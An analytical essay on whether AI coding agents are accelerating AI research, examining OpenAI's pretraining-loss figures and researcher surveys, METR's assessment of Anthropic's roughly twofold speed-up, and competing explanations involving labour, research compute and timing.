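In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different measure of results: the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* calls this measure log-perplexity. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training.

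GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model reached about 0.76, and Pachocki writes that it began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 40 per cent, and the recent model about 47 per cent.

Almost all of this improvement after GPT-4 is new. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes that the series shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, followed by a steep improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. It would be easy to connect the steep part with coding agents, which arrived at about the same time. Pachocki doesn't. In a footnote he attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, "and only in a smaller part to automation", though he adds that AI has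 made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. (METR gives AI a much larger share of the credit for faster progress at Anthropic.)

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz worries that the series may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model as good as GPT-4 would score 1.01 instead of 0.91. Some of the apparent stagnation after GPT-4 could then be an effect of the new tokenizer, and the later acceleration would be less dramatic. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and OpenAI concedes that it has little held-out data.

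Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model, tested on the same text with the same tokenizer, scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This lessens the concern that newer OpenAI models have an unfair advantage on OpenAI's code because they may have seen related code, even if the snapshot itself stayed out of training.

Pachocki also acknowledges that reasoning in steps doesn't lower the loss, even though it makes a model far more capable. Many of OpenAI's experiments from 2023 to 2025 were probably about reasoning, and successes there wouldn't show up in this measure. So the flat stretch in those years doesn't mean that the experiments found nothing.

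Converting the losses into algorithmic efficiency is harder still, because nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, or floor. Gundlach and colleagues found that for small modern Transformers, the reducible loss, meaning the loss above the floor, fell as compute to the power −0.093. With that exponent, going from 0.91 to 0.76 is equivalent to about 7 times the compute if the floor is zero, about 130 times if it is 0.5, and about 1,200 times if it is 0.6. The exponent comes from tiny models and different text, so none of these numbers is an estimate for OpenAI. Each would also combine actual growth in compute with better methods, as the capability score does.

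### How long results take, and who had the ideas

The August experiments came too late to explain most of these results. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described GPT-5.5 as the culmination of two years of research (The Decoder, *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*). But improvements to the later stages of training can reach a released model sooner, because the developer can use them without pretraining a new model.

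OpenAI was already doing reinforcement learning on Astra-class models in July 2026, so it must have settled most of their pretraining design before then. The record month for experiments can therefore have had little influence on GPT-6 Astra's base model. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, could include some of what researchers learned in August, most likely from work on the later stages of training. The 16.4-point trend starts in August 2025, half a year before the median researcher made any real use of agents.

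A delay like this distorts measured progress per experiment. If a laboratory doubles its experiments this year and results take a year to appear, this year's progress divided by this year's experiments halves, even if each experiment is as productive as before. A few months of data from OpenAI therefore can't show whether returns are diminishing or proportional.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its two latest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central, and said models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring named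 only human ideas for both models, Infobae reports.

These are recollections, and people may remember their own contributions better than a suggestion from a program. Still, they are consistent with the speedrun, where agents mostly tuned and combined methods that people had invented. If gains in pretraining are as heavy-tailed as they appear to be, a few central ideas could matter more than thousands of additional runs. More runs would still show sooner which human ideas work. The second researcher's account suggests that they could also help find the missing change in an idea that almost works, which produces no gain until someone finds that change.

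### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

The November report includes a survey that indicates the value of agents better than any count of activity. OpenAI asked members of its research organisation how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months and, in a separate question, how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30 per cent of compute and 40 per cent of headcount. According to iXBT, 101 people took part.

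OpenAI doesn't convert these answers into research effort, but a rough calculation is possible. It uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. A team that would accept 30 per cent less compute to keep its agents must think that the agents at least make up for the loss. At the point of indifference,

gain from agents = 1 ÷ 0.70^0.45 = 1.17

The same reasoning for headcount gives

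gain from agents = 1 ÷ 0.60^0.55 = 1.32

So the agents multiply research effort by either 1.17 or 1.32. Progress would at first be 8 to 15 per cent faster than without them if the parallelisation exponent λ is 0.5, and 17 to 32 per cent faster if λ is 1.

Both answers are about the same agents, so the two results should agree. They may differ because the weights are wrong for OpenAI. If compute had a weight of 0.59 and labour 0.41, both answers would imply a gain of 1.23. A higher weight for compute is plausible because frontier developers spend so heavily on chips.

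Another explanation keeps the weights but assumes that labour can't replace compute so easily. Agents do the work of colleagues, so a team that has them can spare some people. But they also increase demand for chips, and a team with plenty of labour will be reluctant to give up compute. If agents act only by multiplying labour, the headcount answer implies that they multiply it by 1 ÷ 0.60, or 1.67. The compute answer then fits an elasticity of substitution of about 0.43, which is between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates and well within the range where labour and compute are complements. The overall gain is 1.27. But two median answers to hypothetical survey questions are weak evidence, and respondents may not have compared the two sacrifices carefully.

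The answers could be too high or too low. Researchers who have reorganised their work around agents would lose more by giving them up now than they gained by adopting them. On the other hand, a team that had to lose 40 per cent of its people might imagine keeping the best ones, which would make the loss smaller than it looks.

Even so, the survey helps in judging the activity figures. Multiplying labour by 1.67 is equivalent to adding two-thirds of a colleague for every researcher. If researchers work five days in seven, each researcher's 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day come to about eight per working day. An agent-workday would then be worth about a twelfth of a human one. The gain is much smaller than the fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported. A team with a fourfold increase would be willing to give up three-quarters of its headcount.

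### Naam's objection and a reply

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam thinks OpenAI's data undermine forecasts that superintelligence is approaching rapidly. The agents' time horizon for an 80 per cent success rate is about 16 minutes in OpenAI's own research, even after he adjusts the data upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the tools that agents use. At Google it is about 9 minutes.

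Forecasters often estimate a model's time horizon from its ECI score, assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points. Naam finds that these estimates are 33 times too high for OpenAI, which would put the estimated horizon at nearly nine hours. He also finds that the gap is widening. If the score rises 16.4 points a year, the estimated horizon slightly more than doubles between June and October, but he argues that OpenAI's agents improved far less than that. If he is right, agents can reliably take over only small pieces of an experiment, and a rising capability score overstates how much they contribute to research.

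Part of the gap exists because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Naam acknowledges this but says the gap is much larger than tenfold. That is fair, although a full tenfold correction would reduce 33 to about 3.

The best reply is that the 80 per cent threshold does not measure gains at lower success rates. In March, agents succeeded at 23 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, they succeeded at 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, so at these lower success rates the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months. October's success rate fell from 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. If it keeps falling by 11 points each time the length doubles, agents would still succeed 23 per cent of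 the time at about 13 hours, compared with about 3 hours in March. That would be a fourfold increase, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

This rise, from March to October, does not refute Naam, because much of it could have come before June, when his comparison begins. OpenAI warns that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate, and its September post relied on an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded. The two readings are also compatible, because agents can improve quickly on long tasks while still failing too often on short ones to reach an 80 per cent success rate. They succeed at only 25 per cent of requests to write code for running and serving models, and failures like those lower the average.

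Which success rate matters depends on how long it takes to check the agent's work. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and an agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time. If a failed attempt is worthless and the researcher then does the task herself, the agent saves her time on average if she can check its work in less than 83 minutes. She can see at once that a training run has crashed, but a subtle bug that makes a good idea look bad may take longer to find than the experiment took to write. If she misses the bug, the additional experiment leaves her worse informed than before.

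## Anthropic's faster progress and the dispute over its cause

The figures on OpenAI's research come mostly from OpenAI, but Anthropic let outsiders study its research. For eleven weeks in 2026, staff from METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from its use of AI.

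A doubling is large, but Anthropic's activity figures rose far more. By mid-2026 its engineers were merging about eight times as much code as before, and by October staff using the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. This gap could mean that extra research activity produces little extra progress, or that the figures measure different things.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

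METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reprints METR's summary of the data it received. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, past figures on algorithmic efficiency, training compute by type of work, headcount, spending on agents, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

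Readers can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and they do. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

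KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR doesn't take payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a roadmap, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

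### How METR arrived at a doubling

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

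thezvi acknowledges that, from public models alone, one could argue that the score jumped once when the Claude Mythos models arrived and otherwise kept rising at its old pace. A one-time jump would imply slower future progress than a lasting speedup. Suppose the score used to rise 10 points a year and has just risen 19. It will rise about 19 again next year if progress is now faster, but only about 10 if the extra 9 points were a jump. The unreleased models favour a lasting speedup, but they cover only a few months.

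METR considers a wider range plausible than the statistical interval suggests, and would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. The score mainly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. If the company's normal pace was 20 per cent higher than METR measured, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The estimate could also be too low, because some of the growth rates METR saw had risen recently, and a one-year average understates a pace that is still increasing.

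METR's estimate of AI's contribution is even less certain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that is right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which weakens the alternative explanation that Anthropic simply trained bigger models. This doesn't establish that AI caused the faster progress, and METR says only that its interviews and surveys are "consistent with" AI having doubled the pace. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the speed-up began. If so, AI's share of the speed-up must have grown during the year, and a single percentage would not show that change.

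### Eight times the code, twelve times the productivity

| Measure at Anthropic | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | by mid-2026 | about 8 times as much |
| Self-reported productivity with Claude Mythos 5 | mid-2026 | about 6 times the unaided level |
| Self-reported productivity with the newest internal model | October 2026 | about 12 times the unaided level |
| AI R&D work that Claude "leads" | August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
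| Growth of the benchmark score | since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate |

METR (2026) asked in a July note how much more valuable a researcher's work becomes if she produces eight times as much code. The answer depends on how much code matters relative to her other work. Suppose each has a weight of one half, and her other work stays the same. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, eight times the code makes her output √8, or about 2.8, times as valuable. If code is a poorer substitute for her other work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, her output becomes only 1.8 times as valuable. Some of the new code may also be worthless. METR considers the possibility that researchers write it "because vibe coding is fun", meaning that they enjoy letting an AI program for them.

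The 26 per cent figure measures who does the work rather than how much gets done. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works without any human). Claude "leads" at AL4, where it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5. Claude either led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work.

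Having Claude lead 26% of research work would not by itself come close to a twelvefold gain in productivity. If, out of 100 hours of work, the 26 that Claude leads took people no time and Claude gave no help with the rest, people would finish in 74 hours, making them about 1.35 times as productive. For a twelvefold gain, they would have to do those 74 hours of work in just over 8, or about nine times as fast. Claude did help with most of that work, and the twelvefold figure describes a newer model two months later, but a ninefold gain on work that people still lead would be extraordinary.

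Anthropic also had about 30,000 agents running on its main internal platform at any one time in August. If they ran day and night, they worked as many hours as 126,000 people working forty-hour weeks, but nobody believes that Anthropic's research gained the equivalent of that many people.

### Why staff reports run high

The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls on Slack. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

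In May, METR (2026) had already made similar criticisms of a survey used in Anthropic's February risk report, finding fault with its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR's own experiments give a further reason for doubt. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had made open-source developers 19 per cent slower in early 2025. When some of the same developers took part again later, they were about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Newly recruited developers were only about 4 per cent faster.

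Those experiments probably understate the gains, because some developers and tasks that benefit most from AI dropped out of the sample. The developers who took part also used much older tools than Anthropic's staff had in October. But the experiments do show that developers' estimates of their own speed can be very inaccurate.

"Twelve times as productive" is ambiguous too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which dealt with an earlier survey, suggests a strict definition. A fourfold gain would mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, considered even that very unlikely. A looser reading counts how long the same work would have taken without AI. If an agent draws forty charts for a researcher in a day,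 she might truthfully say that they would have taken her two weeks by hand, but she would never have drawn that many herself and may have needed only three.

### Twelvefold labour and the missing progress

Suppose the polls are right anyway. With the weights that Greenblatt uses, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, 12 times the labour at fixed compute gives

12^0.55 = 3.9 times the research effort

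If the rate of progress rose in proportion, Anthropic would be moving 3.9 times as fast as before, about twice the measured speed-up. ("Fixed" here means that compute keeps to its old growth path, since that growth was already part of the old rate of progress.)

METR's July note guesses that research and development as a whole would reach twice its unaided speed when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. This fits the measured result much better. With the same weights, 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2. So if λ, the parallelisation exponent, is 1 and AI labour explains the whole speed-up, the true gain in labour is between three- and fourfold, and the staff overstated it by a factor of more than three.

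The staff's reports could instead be accurate, because if λ is 0.5, a 3.9-fold rise in effort speeds up progress only 2-fold.

The 12-fold figure describes October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average over the year ending that month. A model that finished training in September or October could have done hardly any of the research behind the scores of the models METR studied.

Anthropic's estimates suggest that much of the gain was recent. In the system card for Mythos, it put the overall speed-up from AI at "well short of" twofold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company called its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, partly to find out whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research. That model's system card estimated a speed-up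 of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic may have been too cautious in its assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models as of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

To see how much timing could matter, suppose the gain in labour compounded at a steady monthly rate, from no gain in October 2025 to 12-fold a year later. It would have reached about 3.5-fold after six months, close to the fourfold gain that engineers reported for Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows the resulting speed-up in algorithmic progress, ignoring that further gains get harder to find.

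| | In October 2026 | Average over the year | Average if results lag by three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| λ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

If λ is 1, timing alone explains almost the whole gap, and the staff need not have exaggerated. If λ is 0.5, the twelvefold gain would have produced a smaller speed-up than the one measured. We therefore can't use the gap between 12 and 1.9 to measure diminishing returns or how much the staff exaggerated.

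### What the score owes to training compute

Another problem with the comparison works in the opposite direction. Anthropic's score, like OpenAI's, also reflects growth in training compute, which METR says did not speed up. The algorithmic part of progress must then have sped up by a factor of more than 1.9 to make up for the part that didn't speed up.

Let c be the share of Anthropic's earlier progress that came from growing training compute. If that part continued as before,

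speed-up of the algorithmic part = (1.9 − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Anthropic has not published c. Under the assumptions used above for OpenAI, fourfold growth in training compute accounts for 9 of the 14 points (64 per cent) that frontier models gain each year. The next table includes that value and applies the same formula to both ends of METR's interval.

| Share of earlier progress from training compute | If the score rises 1.5 times as fast | 1.9 times as fast | 2.8 times as fast |
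|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Half | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 64% | 2.4 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

In the last row, algorithmic progress became 3.5 times as fast. This is close to the 3.9 that a twelvefold gain in labour would produce, so the staff reports look less inflated. But 3.5 is an average for the year, and the corresponding average in the earlier table is at most 2.1. So labour alone now explains too little of the speed-up rather than too much.

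I would be wary of the 3.5 figure. By the usual rule of 15 points for a tenfold gain, it would mean that algorithmic efficiency rose about fifteenfold in a year, compared with 2.1-fold before. The highest published estimate for language models is about tenfold. Anthropic's score may respond differently to compute than Epoch AI's, and it may reflect improvements in the later stages of training that measures of training efficiency aren't meant to capture. Still, some correction of this kind is necessary, because c is certainly not zero. The algorithmic speed-up was larger than the headline figure, and something besides faster researchers may have contributed to it.

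### Tadepalli's case for research compute

More chips for experiments are an obvious possible cause of the faster progress. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, published on 28 November, Tadepalli (2026) argues that they account for much of what METR attributes to AI. He had earlier written an explainer showing that AI's help to researchers could be enough by itself to produce the acceleration. In the new essay, he argues that a sensible company whose researchers had such help would buy more compute for them. Allowing for this brings AI's share of the speed-up below half.

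METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict him, because a company could speed up the growth of its experimental compute without changing the growth of its training compute.

He uses Greenblatt's formula and assumes that Anthropic would want to increase research compute in proportion to the gain in labour. The formula supports this assumption if chips cost the same as before, more research is still worth as much to the company, and someone will sell it the chips. In the formula, the contribution of one more chip is proportional to (L/K)^0.55, where L is labour and K is research compute. If AI triples L, an extra chip contributes 1.8 times as much as before, and it continues to contribute more than before until K has also tripled. A company that previously bought chips until another was no longer worth its price should therefore buy more until it restores the old ratio of labour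 to compute.

Suppose that algorithmic progress doubles. The effect on the calculation is large.

| | Gain in labour needed | Extra research compute | Contribution of labour | Contribution of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute keeps to its old path | 3.5-fold | none | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Compute grows in proportion to labour | 2-fold | 2-fold | 1.46 | 1.37 |

In the second row, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45 per cent. If the two together explain METR's 80 per cent and unrelated causes explain the other 20, labour's share is 0.55 × 0.80, or 44 per cent, which is one simple way to get a figure below half.

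Tadepalli says his conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of equation. That seems right for the elasticity of substitution, because both inputs grow in proportion, but the weights matter more. If labour had a weight of 0.80, as Douglas and Verstyuk assumed, its share in this simple version would be 64 per cent. That weight is probably too high for a frontier developer, and a compute weight above 0.45 would strengthen Tadepalli's case.

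The weakest step in this argument is from having an incentive to buy more research compute to actually buying it. Research compute can explain an *acceleration* only if it grew faster than before, and a company that wants more chips may have to wait for them. Anthropic had the money to buy more. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and notes that more revenue means more money for compute. But he describes tenfold growth as Anthropic's longer-term trend. If its research compute was already growing at a similar pace before October 2025, chips explain the fast progress in both periods but little of the difference between them.

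If the polls are accurate, it is also much less plausible that compute grew in proportion to labour. Anthropic would have needed 12 times as much research compute by October as its earlier trend implied, and that trend was already steep. A two- or threefold gain in labour would be easier to match with more chips. Tadepalli's account is therefore most plausible if the staff overestimated their productivity.

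Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an effect of AI. Suppose Anthropic bought the additional chips because AI had made its researchers faster. An estimate of AI's effect on the pace of progress can then reasonably include both the faster researchers and the extra chips, since Anthropic would have had neither without AI. But a prediction of what would happen if the chips were unavailable should credit AI with only labour's contribution. In the example above, keeping research compute on its old path would cut the speed-up from 2.0 to 1.46.

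The second question is the one that matters for Tadepalli's conclusion that his results favour regulations restricting R&D compute. METR wanted to know whether progress was accelerating dangerously, so it makes little difference to METR whether AI speeds up progress by leading to a purchase of chips. But if Anthropic bought the chips because customers were paying it more, AI's help to researchers was not the reason for the purchase, and an answer to the first question should not credit AI research tools with the chips either.

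### No bottleneck found

Tadepalli's argument also affects how we should read METR's other main finding. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It concludes there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects that speeding up researchers doesn't remove the wait for experiments. Researchers can write tests and fix bugs in hours instead of days, but each idea still needs time on a cluster, so the bottleneck shifts to hardware and to checking results. This agrees with what researchers at AI companies said in 2024 about experiments waiting for chips. But O'Shei's argument is general, whereas METR had seen Anthropic's data. Still, METR says that its view of the bottlenecks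 changed several times as it learned more, and that it isn't confident in its current view.

A bottleneck may not have appeared yet for either of two reasons. If research compute stayed on its previous trend while algorithmic progress became 3.5 times as fast, labour must have replaced compute fairly well. That would rule out an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 with equal weights, at which more labour alone could at most double research effort. But if Anthropic bought chips in proportion to its gain in labour, compute did not become scarce, and we can't infer from the episode how well labour can replace it. Figures for the company's research compute before and after October 2025 would help to distinguish these explanations.

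METR also reports no sign of strong diminishing returns, though its staff had expected some. Before they saw the evidence, they thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. They reasoned that ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so other inputs would have to rise remarkably to compensate.

They may have looked too early. Under the Jones law, the boost from a lasting increase in effort takes about fifteen months to fade by half, given the growth in effort and the λ assumed earlier for AI laboratories. Anthropic's researchers had useful agents for less time than that, and their tools kept improving. Their self-reported gain from AI doubled in the few months between Mythos 5 and the newest model. When an input rises this quickly, even a substantial difficulty exponent (β) can be hard to detect.

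There is one reason to think β might still be small here. If algorithmic efficiency really rose fifteenfold instead of 2.1-fold, Anthropic is now about seven times further along than its old path would have taken it. With the exponent estimated for Stockfish, 0.48, the same research effort would now produce progress at only about 40 per cent of the rate it would have on the old path. METR should have been able to notice a slowdown that large, unless effort had grown more than enough to offset it. So either further gains get harder more slowly at Anthropic than they did in computer chess, or efficiency rose much less than the score implies. I think the second is more likely, because the fifteenfold figure depends on an assumed growth rate for training compute and on a rule that researchers derived from other companies' models.
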